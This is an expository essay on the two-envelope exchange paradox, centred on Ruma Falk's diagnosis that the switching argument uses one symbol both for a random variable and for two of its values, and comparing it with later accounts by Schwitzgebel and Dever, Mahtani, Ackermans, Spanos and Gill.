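# Ruma Falk's diagnosis of the two-envelope exchange paradox

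## What is the exchange paradox, and how did Ruma Falk come to it?

The exchange paradox, or two-envelope problem, is a puzzle in probability and decision theory. A short calculation implies that a person holding one sealed envelope of money should trade it for another, although nobody can tell the two apart. The conclusion is absurd, yet each line of the calculation looks correct, and statisticians, economists and philosophers have published dozens of accounts of the error, often conflicting. One of the simplest comes from Ruma Falk, an Israeli psychologist who studied how people reason about chance. In *The Unrelenting Exchange Paradox*, Falk (2008) attributed the error to using a single symbol both for a random variable and for two different values of it.

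### The envelopes and the switching argument

Two envelopes look the same from the outside. Each holds some money, and one holds twice as much as the other. You pick one at random and may keep whatever is in it, but before you open it you get the chance to take the other one instead. The argument for taking it has a standard form, which the mathematician Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, sets out in twelve steps. In substance they are these:

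1. Let A be the amount in the envelope you picked.
2. A is the smaller of the two amounts with probability 1/2 and the larger with probability 1/2.
3. The other envelope holds either 2A or A/2.
4. It holds 2A if A is the smaller amount.
5. It holds A/2 if A is the larger amount.
6. So it holds 2A with probability 1/2 and A/2 with probability 1/2.
7. The expected value of the money in it is therefore (1/2)(2A) + (1/2)(A/2) = 5A/4.
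8. Since 5A/4 is more than A, you gain on average by swapping.
9. Once you have swapped, you can call the amount you now hold B and go through the same reasoning again.
10. By that reasoning you should swap back.
11. A rational person would therefore go on swapping for ever.
12. Opening either envelope is plainly more sensible than swapping for ever, so something has gone wrong.

The first eight steps make the case for switching. If your envelope holds $10, the other holds $20 or $5. The average of those is $12.50, so swapping seems to bring an average gain of $2.50, or 25 percent. The last four steps undermine this result. Nothing in steps 1 to 8 depends on which envelope you hold, so once you swap, the same argument favors swapping back.

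Falk took the argument's wording from Wikipedia, whose article cites Falk. Gill points out this circularity and remarks that the wording is now more or less fixed. This is an odd origin for such a heavily studied argument, and it leaves no named author who could explain what A meant in the steps.

### The terms the argument relies on

A *random variable* is a quantity whose value depends on which of several possibilities is the actual one. For example, D, the number a die will show on its next roll, is a random variable. A *value* is one particular number that a random variable can take. Variables are usually written with capital letters and values with lower-case letters, so D may take the value d = 4.

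The *expected value* of a random variable is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For a fair die it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5, which is not a possible roll. In *The Psychology of Learning Probability*, Falk and Konold (1992) use an explanation from the statistician D. S. Moore: probability describes how often something happens in the long run, and expected value describes how much.

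A *conditional expectation* is an expected value calculated given that some event has occurred. If you learn that the die landed on an even number, the expected value of D rises from 3.5 to (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the possibilities before observing anything. Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides, and you take one out without looking. Your prior is 1/2 for each coin. If you then toss the coin and it lands heads, you should now think it more likely that you took the two-headed one.

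In the puzzle, A is the amount in the chosen envelope and B is the amount in the other, and both are random variables. A prior would assign a probability to each pair of amounts the envelopes might contain, such as $5 and $10 or $10 and $20. The puzzle as usually told includes no prior, and the player knows only that one amount is double the other.

### Why symmetry is not yet a solution

Step 8 has to be false. You chose at random between two envelopes that look alike, so any reason to prefer the one you left behind would be just as good if you had taken it. Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. You are equally likely to have either amount, so swapping is as likely to gain you $10 as to lose you $10, and each envelope is worth $15 on average. The same calculation works for any other pair of amounts.

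The absurdity is even plainer if a second person holds the other envelope. That person can go through the same eight steps and conclude that your envelope is worth 5/4 of theirs. But trading does not change the total in the two envelopes, so it cannot make both of you richer.

In 1988 the economist Barry Nalebuff gave the readers of a column a version of the puzzle in which the players look at their money before deciding whether to trade. The most common reply was a variant of the calculation just given. The two envelopes contain some total Z, and you hold either a third or two thirds of it with equal probability, so you and the other player each expect Z/2. Nalebuff discussed this reply in the follow-up column, *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, under the heading "Close But No Cigar". The reply explains why nobody should trade before the envelopes are open, but it does not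 show what is wrong with the reasoning that makes each player eager to trade after looking inside. Nalebuff thought that, if anything, it deepens the puzzle.

Gill likewise insists that the task in the sealed version is to explain what is wrong with the argument for swapping, which a correct proof that swapping is pointless does not do. This explanation matters even though the player only wants to know whether to swap. Someone who has a good argument for one answer and an apparently good argument for the opposite answer does not yet understand the situation, and has learned nothing that would help them recognise the bad argument in a less obviously symmetrical problem.

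Finding the exact fault also matters because the arithmetic of step 7 is sometimes right. Falk and Konold describe a game in which you first see a positive number W on a card. Somebody then flips a coin out of your sight to decide whether a second card will show W/2 or 2W. You may take either card's number in dollars. The second card is worth (1/2)(2W) + (1/2)(W/2) = 5W/4 on average, so you should take it. Anyone who simply rejects the formula will get this game wrong. A satisfactory diagnosis has to explain why the calculation works for the cards but not for the envelopes.

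### From neckties to envelopes

The Belgian mathematician Kraitchik (1942) described an earlier version of the puzzle, with neckties instead of envelopes, in *Mathematical Recreations*, a book that later writers often date to 1943. Two people each claim to have the finer tie and ask a third to judge, agreeing that the winner must give his tie to the loser as consolation. Each reasons that he knows what his own tie is worth and may lose it, but may also win a better one, so the game favours him, yet it cannot favour both. Since the worth of a necktie is partly a matter of taste, Kraitchik also gave a version in which two people count the pennies in their purses and whoever has more gives them all to the other.

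Kraitchik's own answer was an argument from symmetry. If neither purse can hold more than some fixed number of pennies, say all those ever minted, and every combination is equally probable, then one player's possible gains exactly match that player's possible losses. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for *Scientific American* for many years, retold the puzzle in *Aha! Gotcha* (1982) and complained that this leaves the players' mistake unexplained. Gardner was sure that the game was fair and could prove it, but he could not identify the wrong step in the players' reasoning either, and admitted to having been, in words that Nalebuff quotes, "unable to find a way to make this clear in any simple manner".

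A second line of descent runs through physics. Littlewood (1953), in *A Mathematician's Miscellany*, credited Erwin Schrödinger with a puzzle about two-sided cards. The pack contains, for each number n, 10ⁿ cards with n on one face and n + 1 on the other, and it has no end. A referee draws a card at random and holds it up between two players so that each sees one face. Whoever sees the lower number wins. A player who sees a 5 reasons that the cards with 5 and 6 outnumber the cards with 4 and 5 by ten to one, so the opponent is very probably looking at a 6. The opponent, who is indeed looking at a 6, reasons in the same way about a 7. Both are keen to bet on themselves at even odds. (In Nalebuff's retelling the higher number wins, and each player would rather have the other's side of the card.)

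Littlewood called the idea of such a draw a "monstrous hypothesis" because, whatever number you name beforehand, the numbers on the card are infinitely likely to be greater. The amounts in Kraitchik's purses have an upper limit, unlike the numbers in Schrödinger's pack, and much of the later dispute about the envelopes depends on that difference.

The envelope version of the puzzle seems to have spread by word of mouth. *Notiser* (1986), in the Swedish philosophy journal Filosofisk tidskrift, presented the puzzle and reported that it had passed from Sandy Zabell in the United States to Peter Gärdenfors in Lund, then to Wlodek Rabinowicz in Uppsala, who told the journal's editors. Zabell, a statistician, published on it in 1988 and named the whole family of puzzles the "exchange paradox". According to Gill, Zabell had heard it from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation and passed it to the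 economist Hal Varian, who told Nalebuff.

Nalebuff's main version, unlike the modern one, uses a coin toss. You put some money in an envelope and give it to Ali. Then you flip a coin to decide whether to put twice or half that amount in a second envelope, which you give to Baba. Because the coin decides only the second amount, Ali and Baba are not in the same position, and Ali's situation is that of the player who sees W in Falk and Konold's game. Nalebuff also presented what he called the "original" version, with no coin toss, in which the players know only that one envelope holds twice as much as the other. Gardner included that version in a 1989 book, and it became the standard one.

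Nalebuff published a follow-up the same year, after what he called an overwhelming response from readers. He hoped it would leave no doubt about the flaw in the players' reasoning, but doubts remained. Gill compares the literature since then to a successful film franchise, in which one director after another takes up the same premise, and observes that each new author, Gill included, tends to think the earlier ones missed the root of the matter.

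### Ruma Falk

Falk (1932–2020) was born in Jerusalem and studied mathematics, statistics and psychology at the Hebrew University there. She completed a doctorate in psychology in 1975 with a thesis on the perception of randomness. Her supervisor was Amos Tversky, whose work with Daniel Kahneman documented systematic errors in how people judge probabilities. Falk stayed at the Hebrew University and taught what she called "statistical thinking" to students of psychology and social work. She researched how children acquire the concept of probability and how adults interpret chance and coincidence.

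Much of this work concerned the gap between reciting a definition and being able to use it. Falk and her colleague Maya Bar-Hillel (1983) sorted the ways two events can depend on each other into three classes and discussed the misconceptions about them. The article won them the George Pólya Award of the Mathematical Association of America in 1984. Falk also devised a board game in which children choose which of two coloured discs to spin, one of which offers a better chance of a favourable colour. Parents and educators objected that a child could choose the right disc and still lose. According to Falk and Konold, these critics had failed to separate a correct choice from a favourable outcome, the distinction that the game could teach.

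Falk had met the exchange paradox by the early 1990s. In January 1990 the *College Mathematics Journal* ran a teaser called "Where the Grass is Greener". One card has a positive number on it, the other has half that number, and a coin flip decides which one you see. If you see the number A, the usual calculation gives an expected value of 1.25A for the other card. Falk and Konold used the teaser in a chapter for teachers of probability and added that, by the same reasoning, you should switch without looking at the first card, then switch back, in "a never-ending pendulum swing". They looked for the fault in an unstated assumption about how the numbers got onto the cards, whereas the 2008 paper located it in the notation.

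Falk and Konold's chapter also explains why Falk would want to write about such a puzzle for teachers. A paradox brings two of a student's own convictions into conflict, which gives the student a reason to examine them. Often the problem disappears once someone states the assumptions. But Falk and Konold warned that a teacher who keeps setting traps may convince students that they will never master the subject. On that view, a puzzle belongs in a course only if the teacher can explain afterwards, in terms the students already know, which step they should not have accepted.

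Falk's short paper appeared in *Teaching Statistics*, a journal for statistics teachers. The switching argument suits their classes because a student who has just learned to compute an expected value can check every line and still be fooled. Falk held that the fault lies in failing to distinguish a random variable from its values, a distinction taught in the same first course. If she is right, a teacher can explain the fault without the infinite packs of cards and unbounded priors that fill much of the technical literature. *An Inside Look at the Two Envelopes Paradox* (Falk and Nickerson, 2009), published in the same journal a year later, considers the case in which one envelope is open.

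## What mistake does Falk find, and is it a mistake?

Falk blames the symbol A, which the switching argument uses both for a random variable and for two of its values. In step 2, A has an even chance of being the smaller or the larger amount, which makes sense only for a random variable. Step 4 covers the case where A is the smaller amount and step 5 the case where it is the larger, so A has a different value in each. Step 7 adds the two results as if A were the same number in both, and step 8 compares the total with A again.

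On a natural reading of the steps, using one letter for an unknown and varying amount is a real mistake, and it produces the false 5/4. But people routinely use a letter this way without going wrong, so the diagnosis also needs a rule for when it is allowed.

### The error in dollars

Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. The term 2A applies when you hold the smaller amount, so A is $10 and 2A is $20. The term A/2 applies when you hold the larger amount, so A is $20 and A/2 is $10. The other envelope is therefore worth (1/2)($20) + (1/2)($10) = $15 on average, the same as your own.

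This is hard to see in the algebra of step 7. Half of 2A is A, half of A/2 is A/4, and A + A/4 = 5A/4. But collecting like terms works only if A stands for the same number in each term. In A + A/4, the first A is 10 and the second is 20, so the sum is 10 + 5 = 15. For 5A/4 to equal 15, A would have to be 12, an amount that neither envelope contains.

The formula gives the wrong answer if A means the average amount in your envelope, which is $15. Putting 15 in both places gives (1/2)(30) + (1/2)(7.50) = $18.75, which is $3.75 too much. The average is too high when the other envelope holds double and too low when it holds half. These errors do not cancel, because the formula doubles the overestimate and halves the underestimate. The doubling term is $15 instead of $10, and the halving term is $3.75 instead of $5.

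Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, describes the closely related mistake of equating the actual amount in your envelope with its expected value. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, the expected value is $75, whichever envelope you have. If you don't know which pair of amounts the envelopes hold, the actual amount could happen to equal the expected value. The argument would still fail, because the other envelope has the same expected value as yours, so its expected value would be x, not 1.25x.

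It makes no difference that the player does not know the pair. Let S be the smaller amount and E(S) its average under whatever prior the player has, provided that this average is finite. When you hold the smaller amount, A averages E(S), and when you hold the larger, it averages 2E(S). The expected value of the other envelope is then

E(B) = (1/2) · 2 · E(S) + (1/2) · (1/2) · 2E(S) = (3/2)E(S),

and the same reasoning gives (3/2)E(S) for yours.

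Someone who follows the switching argument takes the even chance from a situation in which A differs between the two cases, then does the algebra as if A were the same in both. People often sum up this mistake as treating the amount in your envelope as fixed, which is imprecise because fixing the amount is not in itself an error. If you fix A at $10 and the envelopes hold $10 and $20, the other envelope certainly holds $20, and the even chance in step 6 disappears. If you fix A at $10 and let the pair vary, the other envelope holds $5 or $20, and A means $10 in both terms. That calculation contains no equivocation, although the two pairs may not be equally probable.

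Before Falk, McGrew, Shier and Silverstein had argued in *The Two-Envelope Paradox Resolved* (1997) that the letter A is used equivocally. On their account, it stands both for the amount in the chosen envelope, with nothing further assumed, and for that amount on the assumption that it is the smaller or the larger of the two. Falk makes very nearly the same point, but contributes the plain vocabulary of a first statistics course.

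Gill accepts that one can blame the inconsistency on using the same symbol for different things, but doubts that anyone can say which things the argument's unknown writer confused. That doubt is about the writer's intentions, and Falk's diagnosis does not depend entirely on them. If steps 4 and 5 are about the two ways one pair of amounts could be distributed, then A has two values, whatever the writer meant.

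### When a letter for an unknown amount is harmless

In the version that Nalebuff published, a coin toss decides whether Baba's envelope gets twice or half the amount in Ali's. Suppose you are equally likely to put $10 or $20 in Ali's envelope. Baba's then holds $20, $5, $40 or $10, each with probability 1/4, which averages $18.75. That is 5/4 of the $15 average for Ali's envelope, so the 5/4 figure, which was wrong for the sealed envelopes, is correct here, and Ali should swap.

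This is a difficulty for a simple version of Falk's diagnosis. Ali's amount is a random variable with two possible values, and the successful calculation uses one letter for both. If that alone were improper, the calculation should have failed.

The two setups differ in whether the doubling or halving is related to the amount the letter stands for. The coin's result is unrelated to how much you put in Ali's envelope, so that amount averages $15 whether the coin doubles it or halves it. With the sealed envelopes, if the other one holds double, yours holds the smaller amount.

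The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, turned this difference into a general rule. (A shorter version appeared in the journal Sorites in 2008, the year of Falk's paper.) Suppose you divide the possibilities into cases and want to write the expected value of a choice in terms of some unknown quantity X. Schwitzgebel and Dever prove that you may do so if two conditions hold:

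- *Constant conditional expectation*: X has the same expected value in every case.
- *Linearity*: within each case, the choice is worth some fixed multiple of X plus some fixed number, though the multiple and the number may change from case to case.

To prove this, suppose case i has probability pᵢ and the choice is worth mᵢX + bᵢ in that case. The true expected value is the sum of pᵢ(mᵢE(X | case i) + bᵢ) over all the cases. Someone who writes X throughout and fills in its average at the end replaces each E(X | case i) with E(X). This is correct if E(X | case i) is the same in every case, because it then equals the overall average E(X). If the conditional averages differ, the substitution puts the wrong number into at least some of the terms.

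Both games satisfy linearity because doubling and halving are multiplications by a fixed number, so whether a calculation succeeds depends on the averages. The table uses the same amounts as above, with $10 and $20 in the sealed envelopes and an even chance of $10 or $20 for Ali.

| Game | What the letter stands for | Its average in each case | Formula for the other envelope | Result | True value |
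|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed envelopes | A, the amount in yours | $10 and $20 | 5A/4 | $18.75 | $15 |
| Sealed envelopes | S, the smaller amount | $10 and $10 | 3S/2 | $15 | $15 |
| Coin toss | A, the amount in Ali's | $15 and $15 | 5A/4 | $18.75 | $18.75 |
| Coin toss | B, the amount in Baba's | $30 and $7.50 | 5B/4 | $23.44 | $15 |

The last row shows the calculation Baba might make. Ali's envelope holds half of B if the coin landed heads and twice B if it landed tails, so Baba could conclude that Ali's is worth 5B/4. The formula fails because B averages four times as much after heads as after tails. So whether the formula works depends on which quantity the letter stands for, not just on the game.

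Schwitzgebel and Dever show that the same error can mislead people where no symmetry makes the wrong answer look absurd. An envelope contains $1, $2, $3 or $4 with equal probability. You may take $3.50, or you may open the envelope and receive twice its contents if they are $1 or $2, and just the contents if they are $3 or $4. Writing X for the contents, you might value the envelope at (1/2)(2X) + (1/2)X = 1.5X. The contents average $2.50, so you would value the envelope at $3.75 and open it. But the four possible payments are $2, $4, $3 and $4, which average $3.25, so you should take the $3.50. The formula treats X as the same in both cases, although the contents average $1.50 when they are doubled and $3.50 when they are not.

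Linearity matters for a different reason. Without it, the calculation can go wrong even when the letter has the same expected value throughout. In another of their examples, a coin decides what goes into an envelope: $10 if it lands heads, and either $0 or $20, with equal chances, if it lands tails. One wager pays the contents after heads and the square of the contents after tails, and a second does the reverse. The contents average $10 whichever way the coin lands, and substituting 10 makes each wager worth $55. But the first is worth $105, because the average of 0² and 20² is 200, not 100.

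Unlike Falk's diagnosis, the two conditions allow a letter to vary in value. Schwitzgebel and Dever imagine a double-or-half bet in which the envelope will hold an odd number of cents if you decline and an even number if you accept, although you expect the same amount on average either way. Before you choose, X has no fixed value, since it might be $1.25 if you decline and $1.26 if you accept. Yet 1.25X is the right value for accepting the bet, because X has the same average either way. A strict ban on using one symbol for several values would rule this calculation out. Falk correctly saw that one letter stands for two values in the switching argument, but the argument fails because the averages of those values differ between the cases.

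### Names, units and ratios

The philosopher Anna Mahtani reached a similar rule through language. *Precis of the objects of credence* (Mahtani, 2024) illustrates the main idea of the book *The Objects of Credence* with a man called Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer and doubts that Eric Blair is one, though both names belong to the same person. How confident someone is in a claim can therefore depend on which name the claim uses. The book's sixth chapter applies this to decision tables, which list the outcome of each choice in each case. "The amount in my envelope" is a name for a sum of money, and you can use it competently without knowing the sum.

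Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, quotes the condition that Mahtani proposes, "sameness of expectation of value". Under this condition, a decision table should name each outcome so that the person deciding expects the thing named to have the same value under every event. "The amount in my envelope" fails because you would expect it to be less if you learned that you held the smaller amount. The condition is in substance Schwitzgebel and Dever's first condition, restated for descriptions. It also relaxes an earlier proposal by Terence Horgan, who wanted terms that pick out the same thing in every possibility the person considers.

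Ackermans objects that Mahtani's condition cannot do quite what she wants. The objection starts from a version of the switching argument that contains no equivocation until its last step. Treat the amount in your envelope as a unit of measurement. Your envelope always contains one unit, and the other contains two units or half a unit with equal probability, so the average of B/A is

(1/2)(2) + (1/2)(1/2) = 5/4.

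This is true, because the ratio B/A is 2 in one case and 1/2 in the other, whatever A is. But the average of A/B is also 5/4, for the same reason. If the average of B/A were a reason to swap, the average of A/B would be an equally good reason to stay, so neither can guide the choice. The mistake is the rule that you should swap whenever the average of B/A is more than 1. The choice should depend instead on the ratio of the average amounts, E(B)/E(A), which is 15/15 = 1 when the envelopes hold 10 and 20.

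Falk's observation still helps to explain why the rule is bad. A unit is $10 when the other envelope contains two units, and $20 when it contains half a unit. Averaging 2 and 1/2 without regard to this is like counting banknotes without looking at their denominations. Contrary to Falk's account, the letter keeps the same meaning throughout the calculation, but someone who takes 1.25 units to be more money than one unit has still overlooked that a unit can be either $10 or $20.

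Other units avoid this problem. If you measure each envelope as a share of the total, A + B, yours contains 1/3 or 2/3, and so does the other, so each averages 1/2. The total is $30 in both cases, so comparing shares gives the same result as comparing dollars.

Mahtani's condition correctly accepts the total and rejects the amount in your own envelope, but Ackermans finds two gaps in it. First, the condition applies to decision tables, and many different tables can give the same expected value. A table with a single event, "whatever happens", satisfies the condition automatically, so the condition does not settle whether it is valid to compare averages of 1 and 1.25. Second, when the possible amounts have no limit and their averages are infinite, the condition accepts the bad table, because the expectation is infinite under both events and so counts as the same.

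Ackermans's repair, *ratio commensurability*, is a condition on the unit Z used to measure A and B. You can safely compare their averages in units of Z if you can divide the possibilities into finitely many cases such that A/Z and B/Z are each constant within every case, and Z has the same finite, nonzero average z in every case. Then E(A) = z · E(A/Z) and E(B) = z · E(B/Z), so for sums of money the envelope with more units on average also has more dollars on average. With the sealed envelopes, A + B meets this condition but A does not. In the coin-toss game Ali's amount meets it, so the 5/4 is valid.

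The repair is sound but departs less from Schwitzgebel and Dever's account than it may appear to. If a choice's ratio to Z is constant within each case, the choice is worth a fixed multiple of Z in that case, which is a special case of linearity. Schwitzgebel and Dever already required a common average, and they also noted, though only in footnotes, that the amounts must be finite. Ackermans adds a clear statement of where the finite average is needed and shows that the ratio argument has true premises but uses a bad rule.

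Ackermans names two responses to Mahtani: a review by Cassell in *Mind* (2025) and Fusco's paper. Fusco would keep the phrase "the envelope I actually have" and change how we value the envelope. For each possibility, you ask what the phrase would refer to if that possibility were actual. If x is the smaller amount, the phrase refers to an envelope worth x in one case and 2x in the other, so keeping and swapping are each worth 1.5x on average. Fusco prefers this to Horgan's restriction, which would also forbid someone who has lost track of the date from reasoning about "today".

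In *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani (2024) doubts that the player is unsure what the phrase refers to. It refers to the envelope in the player's hand, and the player can know that without knowing the envelope's value, just as they can without knowing its weight. This seems right, and it fits Falk's account, in which a person may understand which quantity A is and still forget that it has two possible values. The arithmetic cannot settle the dispute, because Fusco's x is the smaller amount, which has the same expected value in both cases, so Schwitzgebel and Dever would accept the sum without any special theory of meaning.

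### Did Falk accept the faulty probabilities?

In *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, the economist Spanos (2025) criticizes more than a dozen earlier papers, including Falk's and the one by Falk and Nickerson, for taking "at face value" the table in which the other envelope holds x/2 or 2x with probability 1/2 each. Spanos says they then adjust the probabilities until the two envelopes come out equal.

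The charge does not fit Falk's diagnosis, because Falk finds fault with the symbol and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Spanos's own solution also keeps the even odds. Spanos calls the two unknown amounts θ and 2θ, gives each of the two possible arrangements probability 1/2, and gets an expected value of 1.5θ for either envelope, which is $15 if θ is $10. This solution changes the amount that goes with each probability, as does correcting the equivocation that Falk describes.

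Spanos's explanation of the error is also close to Falk's. Spanos argues that the table is spurious because the event X = x "stands for two distinct but unknown values", and treats the need to distinguish clearly between random variables and their values as a principle of probability theory. Seventeen years earlier, Falk had objected that the switching argument fails to make this distinction.

In April 2026 Spanos revised the paper. The charge now applies to the "overwhelming majority" of published papers, still including Falk's, and the diagnosis has moved further from hers. One new objection is that the other amount is not a proper function of x, since a single x leads to both x/2 and 2x. Applied generally, this objection would also reject the correct calculation in the coin-toss game. There, $10 in Ali's envelope leads to either $5 or $20 in Baba's, and the calculation is correct because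 the second amount depends on the coin as well as on x. The revised paper also blames the practice of framing the problem after the player has chosen an envelope and seen the amount x inside. But once a player has seen $10, x is 10 in both terms of the formula, so Falk's complaint about a letter with two values no longer applies.

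## Does the diagnosis still work if the amount in your envelope is held fixed?

Without opening your envelope, you can suppose that it holds some particular sum, a, and ask what the other envelope would then hold on average. If the answer favours swapping for every possible a, looking seems unnecessary. Gill calls this the probabilist's reading of the switching argument, because statisticians tend to adopt it without comment, whereas philosophers more often take step 7 to be about the overall average of B.

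On this reading, step 7 is a conditional expectation. Let p(a) be the probability that a is the smaller amount, given that you hold a. Then

E(B | A = a) = p(a) · 2a + (1 − p(a)) · a/2.

Since a has only one value here, any error in step 7 must come from setting p(a) to 1/2. A random choice gives you an even chance of getting the smaller amount, but that chance is an average over all the amounts you might hold, and p(a) can be higher for some amounts than for others. If you swap, you gain a if you hold the smaller amount and lose a/2 if you hold the larger, so you gain on average whenever p(a) is more than 1/3.

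### A game with three pairs

Suppose the envelopes hold $1 and $2, $2 and $4, or $4 and $8, and each pair is equally likely. Each pair can be handed out in two ways, so there are six equally likely situations.

| You hold | Probability | The other holds | Average gain from swapping | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | $2 | $1 | 1/6 |
| $2 | 1/3 | $1 or $4 | $0.50 | 1/6 |
| $4 | 1/3 | $2 or $8 | $1 | 1/3 |
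| $8 | 1/6 | $4 | −$4 | −2/3 |

If you hold $2 or $4, the switching argument is right, and the other envelope is worth 5/4 of yours on average. If you hold $1, swapping is even better than the argument implies. But if you hold $8, you are certain to lose $4 by swapping, and the last column adds up to zero. In *The Two-envelope Paradox*, the philosophers Clark and Shackel (2000) give the same general reason that Kraitchik gave for the purses: every possible gain has a matching loss that is equally probable.

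With more pairs, swapping brings an average gain at a larger share of the possible amounts, but always swapping still gains nothing overall. Suppose there are twenty equally likely pairs, from $1 and $2 up to $524,288 and $1,048,576. Swapping brings an average gain at every amount except the highest. You hold the highest amount in one game out of 40, but swapping then costs you $524,288, which cancels the average gains from the other 39.

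### Why the chance cannot be one half for every amount

To make p(8) equal to 1/2 in the three-pair game, you would have to add the pair $8 and $16 and make it as likely as $4 and $8. The same problem then arises at $16, and so on without end. An even chance at every amount therefore requires infinitely many equally likely pairs. Probabilities must add up to 1, but these would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*.

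Falk and Konold made this diagnosis in 1992. They asked readers to imagine someone drawing a whole number from 1 to 10, writing it on one card and writing its double on another. If you see 18 you should keep it, and if you see 7 you should switch, since 7 is odd and can't be double a whole number. The switching argument doesn't account for such differences. Anyone who accepts it for every positive number has unknowingly accepted "an impossible statistical experiment".

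For p(a) to be 1/2, the impossible prior must be even across doublings, so that the smaller amount is as likely to lie between $4 and $8 as between $8 and $16. A prior that is even across dollars gives a different result. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, the philosopher Chalmers (1994) supposes that the smaller amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1,000. If you then hold about $100, the other envelope is twice as likely to hold about $200 as about $50. This is because a smaller amount must be within 50 cents of $50 for its double to be within a dollar of $100, and that range is half as wide as the range within a dollar of $100.

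Gill is reluctant to dismiss the argument just because the prior is improper. Someone who knows nothing about the sums might reasonably feel that seeing one of them gives no clue to whether it is the smaller, and Gill thinks standard probability theory may be defective because it cannot represent this state of mind. Proper priors can also approximate that state as closely as you like. In the twenty-pair game, p(a) is 1/2 for every amount but the lowest and the highest. Gill answers that the averages in such games depend on sums that rarely turn up, so step 8 should not rely on those averages. The smaller amount in the twenty-pair game averages about $52,400, yet it is below that in sixteen of the twenty pairs. This objection to averages seems too strong. The full average, which includes the top amount, correctly gives no gain from swapping, and the player goes wrong by leaving out the one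 case in 40 where their envelope holds that amount.

Gill also proves that no proper prior can make the even chance correct throughout. If two amounts are always unequal and you are equally likely to receive either, then the amount you hold cannot be independent of whether it is the smaller. (Two things are independent if learning about one never changes the probabilities for the other.) The proof is short:

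1. Consider only the cases in which you hold the larger amount. In those cases your envelope averages more than the other one.
2. Because the choice was random, the other envelope's average when it is the smaller equals your envelope's average when yours is the smaller.
3. So your envelope averages more when it is the larger than when it is the smaller, which means that the amount in it depends on which it is.
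4. Dependence runs both ways. For at least some amounts, therefore, learning what you hold must change the probability that it is the smaller.

Steps 1 to 3 assume finite averages. If the averages are infinite, you can first replace every amount with a number that rises with it but never exceeds a fixed limit. This keeps the amounts in the same order and makes the averages finite, so the proof still works.

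The proof doesn't use the doubling, so it also covers Kraitchik's purses. It does not imply that p(a) falls steadily as a rises. For example, with Falk and Konold's cards, a 6 is equally likely to be the smaller or the larger number, while a 7 is certain to be the smaller.

### Can the error have more than one location?

Gill concludes that nobody can say which step of the argument is wrong, because that depends on which average the arguer wanted. If it was the overall average of B, the mistake is in the amounts 2A and A/2. If it was the average of B for a given a, the mistake is in the probabilities of 1/2. Steps 6 and 7 are inconsistent with each other, but you can keep either one by changing the other. Gill's title alludes to the opening of Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, in which every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way, because an argument has to be right at every step and so can fail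 in many places.

The theorem shows that the two faults are the same false assumption. On the first reading, the arguer assumes that the amount you hold does not depend on whether it is the smaller, and on the second, that whether it is the smaller does not depend on the amount. These are equivalent because independence is symmetric.

Ackermans describes a third reading, closely related to the ratio argument, in which x is whatever your envelope actually holds and the other holds either 2x or x/2. Treating these two possibilities as equally likely is then reasonable, but the calculation leaves out the fact that x tends to be small when swapping would gain you money and large when it would lose you money. This supports Gill's claim that the location of the error varies, but the arguer has again overlooked the fact in the theorem.

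Falk's diagnosis, that one symbol stands for a random variable and for two of its values, therefore cannot be the only correct one. But it fits the fixed-amount reading better than Gill's conclusion suggests. Of the twelve steps, only step 2 supports the probability of 1/2, and it relies on the random choice of envelope. That choice gives the random variable A an even chance of being the smaller amount, whereas the fixed-amount reading requires an even chance that the particular value a is the smaller. Anyone who passes from one to the other without noticing has confused a random variable with a value, which is half of Falk's complaint. The other half, that the symbol stands for two different values, does not apply to this reading.

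The diagnosis fails completely for an arguer who gets the even chance from somewhere else, for example by reasoning that a person who knows nothing about the sums learns nothing from seeing one. That arguer uses every symbol correctly but assumes an impossible prior.

### A proper prior that always favours swapping

By Gill's theorem, p(a) cannot equal 1/2 at every amount, but swapping raises your expected amount whenever p(a) is above 1/3. Clark and Shackel credit the philosopher John Broome with a prior that keeps p(a) above 1/3 at every amount. The smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and in general 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹. Each probability is two thirds of the one before, and they add up to 1.

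If you hold $1, the other envelope must hold $2. If you hold $2, the pair is either $1 and $2, with prior probability 1/3, or $2 and $4, with prior probability 2/9. Those are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the other envelope holds $1 with probability 3/5 and $4 with probability 2/5, an average of $2.20. The ratio is the same at every higher amount, so for every a above 1

E(B | A = a) = (3/5)(a/2) + (2/5)(2a) = 11a/10.

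This time *a* has one meaning, the prior is proper, and the probabilities are correct. Whatever amount your envelope held, you would gain on average by swapping, yet a person holding the other envelope could say the same.

What is unusual about this game is its averages. The smaller amount is worth

(1)(1/3) + (2)(2/9) + (4)(4/27) + … = 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + …

on average. Each term is a third larger than the one before, so the sum is infinite. Any prior that favours swapping at every amount must have this feature. If the averages were finite, you could average the gains over all the values of a and conclude that B is worth more than A overall, but by symmetry the two are worth the same.

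Having no upper limit on the amounts does not by itself cause the paradox. In another of Clark and Shackel's examples, the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/2 and, for each n from 1 upwards, 2ⁿ dollars with probability (1/3)ⁿ. The amounts have no upper limit, but each envelope averages only $3.75. On average, swapping gains you money if you hold $1 or $2 and loses you money if you hold more, and overall the gains and losses cancel exactly.

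Chalmers argued in 1994 that infinite averages remove the contradiction. Two finite averages can't each be 1.1 times the other, but two infinite ones can, because 1.1 times infinity is still infinity. Any amount you find in your envelope will be finite, and therefore less than the infinite average, so you would always wish you had the other envelope. Chalmers considered this counterintuitive but no longer paradoxical.

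Clark and Shackel object that this explanation would apply to too many cases. They first construct a prior for which the envelopes have infinite averages, but the average gain from swapping, calculated for each a and then averaged over all a, is a finite 7/12 of a unit. They then change the game so that somebody fills your envelope first and then puts half or double that amount in the second, with odds that depend on the amount in yours. They say you should always swap in this game. Its averages are also infinite, so infinite averages alone cannot explain why swapping is pointless in the original game.

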